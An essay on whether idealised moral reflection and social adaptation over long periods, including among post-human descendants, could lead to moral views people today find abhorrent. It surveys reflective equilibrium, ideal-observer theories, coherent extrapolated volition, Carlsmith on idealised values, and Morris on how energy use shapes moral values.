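# Whether Moral Reflection and Social Adaptation Would Lead to Views We Now Find Abhorrent

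## The question and the distinctions it needs

People change their moral views in two broad ways. One is through reasoning, as when someone notices an inconsistency, learns a fact, or meets an argument that has no good answer. The other is through social adaptation, as changes in how people work, fight, marry and raise children shift their views about right and wrong, often without anyone having argued for the shift. Philosophers and writers on the long-run future ask where these processes would lead if they continued for thousands of years or among descendants who are no longer quite human. The result might be a morality that people today would find odd but could learn to accept, or one that approves of things people today regard as among the worst anyone can do. The subject belongs to ethics, the study of what is right and good, and to metaethics, the study of what, if anything, makes moral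 claims true.

### A judge of 1700

Colonial Massachusetts is a convenient first example because educated men there wrote down their convictions and made several of them law. The Puritan judge Samuel Sewall opened *The Selling of Joseph* (1700), one of the first American pamphlets against slavery, with the claim that liberty is "in real value next unto Life". Another Puritan judge, John Saffin, replied in *A Brief and Candid Answer* (1701). He argued that God had ordained ranks among men, "some to be born slaves", and that an equal right to liberty would "invert the order that God hath set in the world". It would also imply that providence was unjust, which he believed nobody should dare even to think.

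The law was harsh on religious dissent. Massachusetts and New York passed nearly identical statutes against Catholic priests in 1700. Under New York's *An Act against Jesuits and Popish Priests* (1700), a priest who stayed in the colony past 1 November faced life in prison, and death if he escaped and was recaptured. Anyone who knowingly sheltered a priest had to pay £200 and stand in the pillory for three days. There is no evidence that Massachusetts ever imposed its penalty, according to the Commonwealth Museum's *Welcome (or Not?)*, an exhibition on newcomers to the colony, but Boston had hanged the Quaker Mary Dyer and three others about forty years earlier. OutHistory's *Buggery Law* reproduces a 1697 Massachusetts statute that made sex between men, an act "contrary to the very Light of Nature", punishable by death. That penalty lasted until 1805.

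If Saffin could see the present, he would find Catholic priests saying Mass openly in Boston. UN News' *UN resolution urges reparations for slavery's 'historical wrongs'* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the UN General Assembly declared the transatlantic slave trade the gravest crime against humanity, by 123 votes to 3 with 52 abstentions. The resolution's call for reparations was itself contentious, so a vote against the resolution need not be a defence of slavery. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026), which covers 25 countries, reports that only 5% of adults in Germany and Sweden call homosexuality morally unacceptable. Saffin would probably find the condemnation of slavery impious and the acceptance of homosexuality monstrous.

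Saffin's financial stake complicates the case. He held a man named Adam in slavery and had broken a promise to free him, and Sewall was helping Adam sue. Philosophers usually give weight only to *considered judgements*, which a person makes calmly, with adequate information and without a personal stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* traces the idea to John Rawls. Saffin's opinion of slavery does not meet that standard. Sewall's pamphlet also complicates the case, because it shows that a man of the same faith and profession could already reach something like the modern view in 1700.

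People today also disagree with one another. The share of people calling homosexuality morally wrong is 39% in the United States, 93% in Indonesia and 96% in Nigeria, so many people today would agree with Saffin on this subject. Opinion can also shift one way and then back. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts the share of Americans who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable at 40% in 2001, 71% in 2022 and 62% in May 2026.

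We can also imagine a person of today in Saffin's place. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines Benjamin Franklin dropped into the early 21st century. Yudkowsky thinks Franklin might well agree that life had improved but would still be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". He thinks a good future would likewise disturb people living today, because it would be better. He also warns that what shocks us isn't necessarily right, since most possible changes make things worse.

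The warning seems at least as important as the prediction, because the change since 1700 can be read in two ways. Perhaps people since Saffin corrected his mistakes, and their descendants will correct theirs. Or perhaps people since Saffin simply changed, and approve of the change because it produced them. The reversal by itself doesn't show who is right. If Saffin saw the world of 2026, he would say that his descendants had lost their way. Most people today say that Saffin was wrong, and would say that their own descendants had lost their way if they brought slavery back.

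### Four questions in one

Asking whether moral change would lead somewhere abhorrent runs together four questions, and an answer to one leaves the others largely open.

1. Is there an endpoint, and is it shared? An *endpoint* is the moral view at which a process of reflection or adaptation settles, if it settles. *Convergence* means that different starting points lead to the same endpoint.
2. How far does the endpoint lie from present convictions?
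3. Is reaching it an improvement? The alternative is *value drift*, a change in values that nothing marks as an improvement.
4. What should people believe and do now, given the answers to the other three?

The third question is easy to confuse with the second. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky reports a common objection to the hope of making decisions that will look good in hindsight. The objection is that later generations will judge people today harshly, just as people today judge the past, but that "it's just about random changes". Someone who accepts this can agree with Yudkowsky about how shocking the future will be and still deny that we can learn anything from the shock. The fourth question is also separate, because a person might be certain that wiser descendants will reach some conclusion and still wonder whether to adopt it today, without seeing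 their reasons.

A similar division appears in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how the long-run future might go well. The essay asks whether most people with power would come to share an ethical view, whether that view would be accurate, and whether it would motivate them to act. These questions are separate because people could all agree on a mistaken view, or agree on an accurate one and not act on it.

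Convergence and distance are the pair people most often confuse. Forethought has a helpful image here. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whatever directions they chose. If they walk a hundred miles, even a slight difference in heading leaves them far apart. So present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement. But a long walk does not force people apart either, since two walkers bound for the same town will meet there. All four combinations are possible:

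| | Close to present convictions | Far from present convictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Views converge** | Nearly everyone settles on a tidier version of views already common, with slavery and torture still wrong | Nearly everyone settles on a morality few people now would recognise, such as one in which only total happiness counts |
| **Views scatter** | People go on disagreeing about familiar things, such as how to weigh liberty against equality | Groups end with moralities alien to people today and to one another |

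The independence has limits, and a little geometry shows where they are. Suppose two people, A and B, now hold views $P_A$ and $P_B$ and would end at $E_A$ and $E_B$, and let $d$ be the distance between two views. Then

$$d(E_A,E_B) \le d(E_A,P_A) + d(P_A,P_B) + d(P_B,E_B).$$

If everyone's moral views change only a little, those views cannot end up much further apart than they are now. For two people who disagree to reach the same view, at least one of them must move at least half the distance between them. A Swede who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality and a Nigerian who thinks it gravely wrong cannot come to agree unless at least one of them changes their mind. Nobody has an agreed measure of distance between moralities, so the arithmetic is only an illustration, but it shows that "close to present convictions" has to mean close to the convictions of some particular person or group.

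### The two processes and where they might lead

*Idealised reflection* is moral thinking as it would go with full information, consistency and unlimited time. An example would be Saffin thinking for centuries, with complete knowledge of what slavery was like for Adam and nothing to lose by the answer. Philosophers have proposed several procedures for it and disagree about which to use. The result need not be comfortable. The dominant method in moral philosophy is to seek *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person has adjusted principles and judgements until they agree. Rawls relied on convictions such as the wrongness of racial discrimination and religious intolerance, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called them only "provisional fixed points" and allowed that a person's sense of justice might shift radically.

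*Social adaptation* is change in a group's moral views that comes from its circumstances and from what helps groups persist, whether or not anyone reasons their way to the new views. Forethought gives the Mormon Church as an example. The church endorsed polygamy for much of the 19th century, and the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their disapproval is presumably sincere, but it does not seem to have started with argument.

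In practice the two processes mix. Many countries gave up slave trading and slave owning under pressure from Britain, so even the end of slavery, the usual example of change through moral reasoning, was partly adaptation.

Either process could produce a *surprising conclusion*, a moral view that people today would not have predicted, whether or not they could come to accept it. Yudkowsky tried to invent one by imagining a better society that would offend his own values. He came up with a world where people hide science textbooks and treat open talk about science as spoiling the ending, and after a while the idea began to appeal to him. An *abhorrent conclusion* is a moral view that approves of something people today firmly hold to be gravely wrong. The modern view that sex between men is permissible would have been an abhorrent conclusion to the legislators of 1697.

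A conclusion counts as abhorrent here only if it approves of something people today find gravely wrong. If a future society merely condemned something that is ordinary today, as people today condemn Saffin's household, its conclusion would be surprising but not abhorrent. The line is not sharp, because a severe enough condemnation can lead a society to approve of treating the people it condemns in ways that people today would find gravely wrong.

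### Truth and error

Whether an endpoint could be mistaken depends partly on what moral claims are. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. A realist can say that slavery was wrong in 1700 even if everyone in Massachusetts, Adam and Sewall included, would have approved of it after unlimited reflection.

According to *idealising subjectivism*, by contrast, what an idealised version of a person would value determines what is valuable for that person. If Saffin, fully informed and perfectly consistent, would still have prized a fixed order of masters and servants, then that order was valuable for him, and there was no further fact about its value that he had missed. The actual Saffin could still have been wrong by misjudging what his idealised self would value.

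Forethought argues that if realism is true, people are more likely to agree, but the view they agree on may well strike most people as weird or even alien. If subjectivism is true, morality stays closer to what each person already wants, and there is much less reason to expect different people to agree. On this account, the frightening outcome, in which people converge on a view far from ours, is more likely under realism, which is also the theory that gives such a view the best claim to be correct.

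*Fallibilism* is the view that any moral judgement could be mistaken, including those people hold firmly. A fallibilist can still doubt some judgements more than others. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams gives the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they still crucified people and kept slaves.

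Williams uses arithmetic to illustrate why confidence in each part of a moral outlook does not by itself justify confidence in the whole. If a person is 95% confident of each of fifteen claims of the form "this practice is not a moral catastrophe", covering the prison system, world poverty and so on, and the claims are independent, the person should be only $0.95^{15} \approx 46\%$ confident that all fifteen are true. Independence is a strong assumption, and the figure would be higher if one underlying error would make many of the claims false together. Williams nevertheless thinks the real figure is lower than 46%, because the list of possible catastrophes is much longer than fifteen and some of them deserve more than a 5% chance.

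### Post-human descendants

Much of the writing on this subject concerns *post-human descendants*, beings who succeed present-day people and whose minds or bodies differ so much from ours that "human" no longer fits well. They might be enhanced people, still biological but altered by genetic or other means. They might be uploads, which are computer programs that reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain and could modify themselves. Or they might be artificial minds built from scratch.

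Such successors widen the range of possible endpoints because they do away with the human biology that stayed much the same through all the moral change since 1700. Saffin and a reader today have much the same kind of brain. Both grow up slowly, age, feel pain, desire sex, fear death and love their kin. This may be why parts of Saffin's pamphlet still sound like common sense, such as the remark "I may love my servant well, but my son better". A being that could copy itself, or switch off its own fear of death, has no obvious reason to keep rules that developed among creatures who could do neither.

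The differences could also multiply. Forethought expects that some people would stay basically human while others changed themselves in many different ways, and that they might take advice from AIs with different training and personalities. It also raises the possibility of digital minds designed to do servile work without ever complaining and to truly enjoy it. Saffin's claim that some people are born slaves was false, but engineers might one day create beings for which something like it is true. People today have no settled view on whether that would be acceptable.

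A wider range of possible endpoints is not evidence for any particular one. Post-human descendants could decide to keep most of what people now value, and might be better able to live by it than people are.

### Five sample verdicts

The idea of a surprising or abhorrent morality is vague without examples, so the list below gives five moral claims that reflection or adaptation might conceivably lead to. Some have serious defenders today and others have almost none. Determining which would be abhorrent, and whether any can be ruled out, needs separate analysis.

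- Farming animals for food is an atrocity.
- Favouring one's own children is wrong.
- Humanity should give way to happier beings.
- Sentient life should come to a painless end, by deliberate action if necessary.
- Torture for amusement is permissible.

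## Idealised reflection: the procedures proposed and how they are chosen

Whether reflection could bring anyone to approve of torture for amusement, or to condemn parents for favouring their own children, depends on what counts as reflection. Philosophers have proposed several procedures. In some of them a person starts from present convictions and adjusts them. In others the starting point is an imaginary judge who knows far more than any real person, and whatever this judge would approve of or want is right or good. These are the main proposals:

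| Procedure | What goes in | What happens to it | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reflective equilibrium | A person's considered judgements | The person finds principles that fit them | A few stray judgements |
| Wide reflective equilibrium | The same, plus rival principles, arguments and theories from other fields | The person adjusts judgements and principles to each other | Anything, given a reason |
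| Radical reflective equilibrium | All of that, plus formative experiences | The person revises wherever reflection leads | Anything, however firmly held at the start |
| Firth's ideal observer | The facts about an act | An all-knowing, impartial judge reacts to them | Nobody's present views have any standing |
| Brandt's and Railton's informed person | A person's present desires | Full and vivid information changes them | Any desire that does not survive the facts |
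| Lewis's dispositional theory | What "we" are disposed to value | We imagine the thing in question under ideal conditions | Values that rest on poor acquaintance |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The minds of all living people | An AI predicts what they would want if they were wiser | Anything, including the procedure |

### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls set out the narrow and wide versions of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed the wide one. In the narrow version, which neither endorsed, a person looks for principles that match their existing judgements and only smooths out irregularities. Saffin would probably have kept his views about rank and organised them under one principle.

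Someone seeking wide reflective equilibrium has to consider every principle their judgements might plausibly fit, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as psychology and economics. When a principle and a judgement clash, they may revise either. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and he settled for comparing his own principles with a few familiar rivals.

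Daniels guarded against circular support by requiring background theories to rest on judgements of their own. Suppose someone rejects free will only because they believe that nobody should be very badly off. Rejecting free will then adds nothing to the case for helping the badly off, because it depends on that same belief.

Michael DePaul, who proposed the radical version, contrasted it with a conservative one in which people revise their judgements only to remove inconsistencies, and the stronger initial conviction wins. He remarked that in the conservative version a machine could perhaps do the rest once it had the starting judgements. In the radical version people may drop even their firmest convictions, and someone who reads Marx or Nietzsche may undergo something like a conversion. Experiences other than arguments also count. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the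 example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives of black working-class women. The film may correct a bias from his upbringing even if it contains no philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Rawls and Daniels were closer to the radical view than DePaul thought, so the wide and radical versions may be able to change a person's views to about the same extent. They differ more over whether a film can legitimately take the place of an argument.

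Philosophers also disagree about which judgements to include. Rawls admitted only considered judgements, which rules out those in which a person has a personal stake. This rule excludes Saffin's opinion of slavery, but it might exclude Adam's as well. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), pointed out that it seems to stop a person of colour from relying on the judgement that people of colour deserve equal consideration. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (2022), think this reading is unfair to Rawls, but they would still drop his filter and let people weigh suspect judgements along with the rest.

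Knight would keep most of the filter but drop Rawls's requirement that judgements be confident. Suppose someone holds ten hesitant judgements that fit principle P and one firm judgement that fits a rival, Q. If only confident judgements count, Q has more support, even though P fits far more of what the person thinks.

### Ideal observers and informed advisers

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all vividly at once, has no personal interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. This procedure could lead a person to views far from their current ones, because it doesn't use anyone's present convictions. The only limit is the requirement that the observer be otherwise normal, since an observer with human psychology presumably still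 reacts to suffering roughly as people do.

Richard Brandt distrusted considered judgements because he saw no reason to think that more strongly held beliefs are more credible, and he thought a coherent set of moral beliefs could still be false. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he proposed testing desires instead, through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and the desires that survive count as rational. Many ordinary desires might not survive, but a cruel desire would if it did not depend on ignorance.

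Peter Railton's version, from the 1980s, separates the person who knows everything from the person who has to act. In his example, a sick traveller craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make things worse. A fully informed version of him would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. The informed self might have very odd tastes, but it advises someone who lacks its knowledge, so its advice can be fairly familiar. This is an account of what is good for one person. For moral rightness, Railton combined full information with equal concern for everyone's interests.

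*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) gives the most general statement. Lewis held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He thought that to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wishes the craving would go away does not value cigarettes. He took the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. How far this leads from present convictions depends on who "we" are, a question Lewis said his definition raises. A being with no fear of death, for example, might desire to desire quite different things.

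### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) set out to say what a superintelligent AI should aim at if its builders did not want to impose their own values. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. An AI following this proposal acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and extrapolates them in the way people would want.

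The AI can set some desires aside because it considers what we would want if we were more like the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Growing up together matters because people shape one another, and nobody's values would develop normally in isolation. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%.

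Yudkowsky also offers a rough measure of how far a volition lies from the present self, based on how hard it would be to explain:

- At short distance, the person would agree readily once they heard the explanation.
- At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious.
- At long distance, the person would find the conclusion blankly incomprehensible.

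On this scale, a conclusion can be abhorrent without being very distant. Sewall's contemporaries hated the idea that sex between men is permissible, though they could easily understand it.

The procedure sets no limit on how distant an extrapolated wish can be from people's present ones, but Yudkowsky wanted distant wishes to have less power, especially to require actions rather than forbid them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation became too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop rather than guess. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the aim as combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human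 species and acting on what has the most coherent support among them. His proposal therefore faces many of the questions that philosophers raise about Rawls's method.

### The suit and the drowning child

A small example shows how much depends on the details. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a man called Giovanni who has three convictions:

1. It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
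2. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Giovanni accepts that letting the child drown is impermissible, that buying the suit is permissible, and that either both acts are permissible or neither is. These three claims cannot all be true, but any two of them are consistent, so he can restore consistency by giving up any one.

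Carlsmith's Giovanni would give up the claim that the cases don't differ. He would then have to explain how they differ, perhaps in distance or in the number of other people who could help. This option keeps him closest to how most people live, but his explanation also has to hold in other cases. If the relevant difference is distance, he would have a weaker duty to a child drowning on another continent even if he could save that child by pressing a button. McPherson notes in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* that Peter Singer and Peter Unger both rely on the thought that mere physical nearness cannot matter morally.

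If Giovanni gives up the permission to buy the suit, his morality becomes far more demanding, because the same reasoning applies to holidays, restaurants and pianos. Another of Carlsmith's characters is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano when the money would save several lives in expectation. Giovanni would have to regard that purchase as no better than walking past several drowning children. He might try to soften the demand by saying that people may spend freely once they have given enough. But if he still thinks the cases don't differ, he must also accept that someone who has rescued enough children may walk past the next one.

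Or he could give up the conviction about the pond and conclude that people may let a child drown to save a suit. That conclusion is abhorrent, while the demanding morality is merely surprising. Yet each is consistent and requires only one change to the same set of beliefs.

The procedures would probably treat Giovanni differently. In narrow reflective equilibrium, he gives up his weakest conviction and keeps buying suits. In the wide version, he also has to consider the argument about nearness, and he might not be able to answer it. An ideal observer who pictures both children equally vividly would probably condemn the purchase, but this may be because Firth's definition removes the differences in vividness that make the nearby child seem special. Someone who thinks closeness really matters would say that Firth had settled the question in advance.

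### The random killer

Giovanni starts from convictions that most people share, but Kelly and McGrath considered someone who doesn't. Suppose a person judges, calmly and confidently, that everyone has a moral duty to kill at random now and then. Rawls's conditions do not exclude this judgement, because they concern the circumstances in which a judgement is made, not its content. The person might adjust every other belief to fit it and reach equilibrium without making any mistake.

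Kelly and McGrath contrasted this with science. Someone who starts with baseless beliefs about fruit flies but correctly applies the best scientific methods will end up correcting or abandoning those beliefs. They concluded that reflective equilibrium works only if some starting judgements are already reasonable, and that the interesting question is how to recognise those judgements, which reflective equilibrium cannot answer.

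Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that the mere possibility of such a result does not discredit the method. They point out that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also seems absurd at first. If the duty to kill survived a truly wide search, they argue, we could explain why our first reaction to it was mistaken. They also think it is extremely unlikely to survive. The killer would have to answer arguments from human rights and the Golden Rule, find systematic principles that cover a wide range of cases, and take seriously the views of other competent judges. A conviction with no support elsewhere makes the whole outlook less credible, so the arguments against it should outweigh it, however strongly it was held at first.

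This seems right about human beings as they are. But Rechnitzer and Schmidt say their estimate rests on assumptions about the moral commitments people actually have. They quote Daniels, who wrote that to imagine giving up the judgement that inflicting gratuitous pain is wrong, we might have to imagine "persons quite unlike the persons we know". Daniels meant this as a reason for confidence, but it is less reassuring when we ask what post-human descendants might come to think.

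A good argument may also fail to persuade. McPherson points out that some people still believe the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of losses makes a win more likely, despite compelling arguments against it. As a teenager, he lost money to a friend on the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, after the friend had clearly explained the right answer. The random killer might likewise hear every argument about human rights and remain unmoved. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would answer that the killer has not duly considered those arguments. But if "duly" means giving reasons the weight they really have, we need a standard for that weight, and Kelly and McGrath can fairly say they were asking for that standard.

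Rechnitzer and Schmidt concede that if the duty to kill survived a properly wide search, the person would be reasonable to accept it. Other people could still reach a different equilibrium and act on it, presumably by stopping the person from killing.

Edward (2022), in *Against evil reflective equilibrium*, tries another defence of reflective equilibrium. A person who uses the method presumably thinks that people ought to use it, and that judgements made in fear don't count. If this person adopted the principle that one must kill a few people at random in any crowded situation, everyone would be frightened much of the time, and hardly anyone could use the method. The principle would therefore undermine the person's own way of justifying principles.

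Edward claims only that this will "hopefully" prevent evil equilibria, and he wonders in a footnote whether evil principles for very peculiar contexts could still be accepted. They probably could, since rare, secret killings would leave most people calm, and a social order like the one Saffin defended would leave at least the masters calm. Edward's defence also depends on Rawls's filter for calm judgements, which Rechnitzer and Schmidt want to abandon, so a defender of reflective equilibrium cannot simply combine the two replies.

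### Why idealise at all?

A moral realist can say that the random killer has reached equilibrium and is still wrong, but an idealising subjectivist cannot if the killer would still approve of the killing after the right kind of idealisation. So idealising subjectivists need to choose the right idealisation and give a reason for idealising at all.

The usual reason for idealising is that without it nobody could be mistaken. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, argues against the simple view that an act is wrong for a person if and only if that person disapproves of it. If that were so, everyone would already be as morally discerning as they could be, and further reflection would be pointless.

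David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists are not entitled to appeal to idealised attitudes. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on the watch, so a failing watch can get it wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, a slow watch would be right and nobody would have that reason to charge it. Realists can idealise for the ordinary reason, since a calm and informed judge is more likely to find the moral truth. Subjectivists cannot give this reason because they think there is no independent truth to find. If Saffin's attitudes determine what is valuable for him, they need some other reason to count the attitudes of a calmer, better-informed Saffin instead of the ones he has.

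Idealisation can give people information that helps them get what they already want. Carlsmith describes a man called Alfred who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. But subjectivists usually want idealisation to do more than correct such mistakes. Carlsmith's Harriet takes sadistic pleasure in the thought of her co-worker failing and wishes she didn't. She may have all her facts right, so correcting factual mistakes won't remove the desire.

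Other defenders compare value with colour. Perhaps colour depends on how things look to us, yet we trust how they look in daylight over how they look under a yellow street lamp. The comparison shows that relying on some reactions over others can make sense even without an independent truth. It seems weaker in ethics, where people disagree about which conditions are good. Enoch replied to the philosopher David Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again asking why some of our responses should be privileged over others.

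### Who chooses the procedure?

Subjectivists who idealise anyway still have to say which procedure counts, since brainwashing also gives people new values and nobody regards it as improving their judgement. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. It could have authority regardless of what anyone thinks of it, because of people's actual attitudes, or because of their idealised attitudes.

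Full information is the best candidate for a procedure with authority over everyone, because people who know everything have nothing left to learn about the world. Carlsmith's main objection is that facts alone don't resolve conflicts between values. If Giovanni can't work out from what he knows now how much weight to give simplicity against intuition, he won't be able to with perfect knowledge of the world either. The result may also depend on the order in which he receives the information, and a mind that could hold it all might be the size of a galaxy and hard to recognise as his. Requiring empathy or calm as well means making value judgements. Carlsmith asks why anyone should trust calm judgements over heated ones if there is no independent truth for calm people to see more clearly.

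Wide reflective equilibrium cannot settle which procedure to use. McPherson points out that anyone following it has to consider all reasonable arguments, including arguments about method, so every dispute about how to reflect becomes one more thing to reflect on. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, largely accepts this charge. He replies that the method still rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgements deserves special authority.

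If people's actual attitudes select the procedure, its authority over them is easier to explain, but a person's attitudes about procedures often conflict too. Telling such a person to use the procedure they favour is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. This approach also gives attitudes about procedures more authority than other attitudes. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. Both desires are hers, and it isn't obvious why the second should override the first. And if her current preferences determine the procedure, nobody can say that she has chosen a bad one, yet some people would choose to lock in their beliefs early and never learn anything that might disturb them.

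The practical choices are hard as well. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes an ideal retreat for moral reflection, with a superintelligent adviser and simulated copies of oneself to experiment on. Someone who spends years there alone may grow lonely, but any companions will influence their views. If the outside world is paused, nobody suffers while the person thinks, so the urgency that drives much moral commitment may fade. A person has to settle these matters before reflection begins, and the essay concludes that someone qualified to do so may be equally qualified to form some firm moral convictions straight away.

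Carlsmith's remaining option is to choose the procedure that one's idealised self would choose. This is circular because it leaves open which idealisation to use. Requiring only that a procedure produce a person who endorses it is too weak a test, since someone who brainwashed Giovanni into wanting nothing but paperclips could also get him to describe the experience as seeing the light.

Checking each step of reflection leads to a regress. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten copies must think for a thousand years about each step and approve it. Carlsmith asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers to check the checkers. Since the output is supposed to define what is valuable, any stopping point seems arbitrary. A reader of his essay suggested taking small steps, with each slightly improved self deciding how to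 take the next. This may be sensible, but the reader accepted that even simple steps involve value judgements, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

Carlsmith takes seriously the reply that we can tolerate some indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. Similarly, there may be better and worse values for a person even if no single procedure defines them. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and none of the remotely plausible ones would want to torture cats. Where these selves all agree, he can call the alternative a mistake without deciding which one to defer to.

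This helps most with extreme cases and with people whose starting values resemble Carlsmith's. It helps much less with Giovanni, whose plausible idealised selves might all refuse to let the child drown but still disagree about the suit. Even if a person's idealised selves agree, he still has to choose whether to follow them. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answered that the friend would be free to reject that self, because the fact that he would become a Voldemort under certain conditions is just another fact he would have to decide how to respond to.

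## Social adaptation: how a group's morality changes with its way of life

Moral views change even when people disagree about how to reflect. Most people who oppose slavery today never supported it and never needed an argument against it, because they grew up in societies that had already given it up. Arguments like Sewall's helped bring this about, as did changes in how people worked, how rich they were and who could cause trouble for whom.

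### Three mechanisms

In *selection among groups*, groups whose values help them grow, keep order or win wars replace other groups, or other groups copy them to keep up. Darwin gave a biological version in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), in which the communities with the most sympathetic members flourish best and raise the most offspring. Selection can also be cultural. In an 1871 letter quoted in the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Moral Nature*, the writer John Morley told Darwin that communities select ideals of character through opinion, law and custom, and that these ideals pass between generations "in the air".

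*Response to conditions* can change people's values within a single lifetime. If those values depend partly on how rich or safe people are, the same people will change their minds as they become richer or safer, even if no group replaces another.

*Pressure from the harmed* works through conflict. People harmed by the current rules become unhappy and uncooperative, and if they can organise, others have to take more account of them.

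| Mechanism | Likely pace | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among groups | Usually slow, over many generations | Groups with less useful values shrink, lose to their rivals or imitate them |
| Response to conditions | Fast, within a lifetime | The same people change their minds, and may change back if conditions do |
| Pressure from the harmed | Uneven, with long delays and sudden concessions | Groups that can organise gain more than groups that can't |

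All three may have helped to end slavery, but they lead to different outcomes if they continue. Selection favours whatever helps a group persist, which can include cruelty. Pressure from people the rules harm should at least make those rules less cruel to anyone who can resist them.

### Morris on energy

The archaeologist Ian Morris was working on a dig in the Greek village of Assiros in 1982 when an old man rode past on a donkey. His wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man, Mr. George, replied that she didn't have a donkey. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris attributes the answer and the students' surprise to how societies get their energy. He argues that each source of energy favours a certain way of organising society, which rewards certain values. Mr. George had largely the values of farmers, and the students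 had the values of people who burn coal, oil and gas.

The table below summarises Morris's account, drawing mostly on *Review: Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The figures for violent death are very rough because ancient foragers left only bones and tools.

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Resist it | Revere it | Mostly reject it |
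| Unequal wealth | Think it wrong | Think it fair | Tolerate it more than foragers do |
| Male dominance | Accept it in a loose form | Insist on it | Mostly reject it |
| Violence | Often tolerate it | Tolerate it less | Tolerate it least |
| Chance of a violent death | About 10% | About 5% | About 0.7% |
| Energy per person per day | About 20 megajoules | 20 to 150 megajoules | About 500 megajoules |

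Foragers move around, so they can't accumulate much, and anyone who dislikes a bully can leave. When someone tries to become a chief, the others form what Morris calls a coalition of losers to stop him.

Farmers stay in one place and need irrigation, roads and armies. Morris thinks that societies with kings and ranks handled these tasks better and gradually displaced or converted other societies. Landowners also needed workers, but families with enough land preferred to farm it themselves, and wages were too low to tempt them away. So landowners forced people to work. Ploughing rewarded upper-body strength, women had more children than forager women did, and men with land to pass on wanted to be sure who their heirs were. Morris thinks this pushed farming societies towards male dominance. Rulers punished private violence because they wanted their subjects to work and pay taxes.

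As factories spread, wages rose enough to attract free workers, who could also buy what the factories made, while slaves and serfs mostly couldn't. Men had no advantage in office work, and birth rates eventually fell. Societies that used everyone's talents then did better than those that restricted most people to fixed roles.

Morris argues that most farmers sincerely believed in what he calls the Old Deal, in which some people have a duty to command and others to obey. Even rebels usually accused a particular king of breaking the deal and wanted a better king.

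In a podcast interview with Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, Morris said that energy sets the advantages and disadvantages of people's decisions, and that people have to discover which choices benefit them because they don't know in advance. He does not claim that energy fixes what people think. He described liberal democracy and the centralised Soviet and Nazi systems as rival attempts to run a high-energy society. This makes it hard to predict values using his theory. Someone who knew in 1930 that industrial societies would favour new values could not have worked out from their energy use which of these rivals would win.

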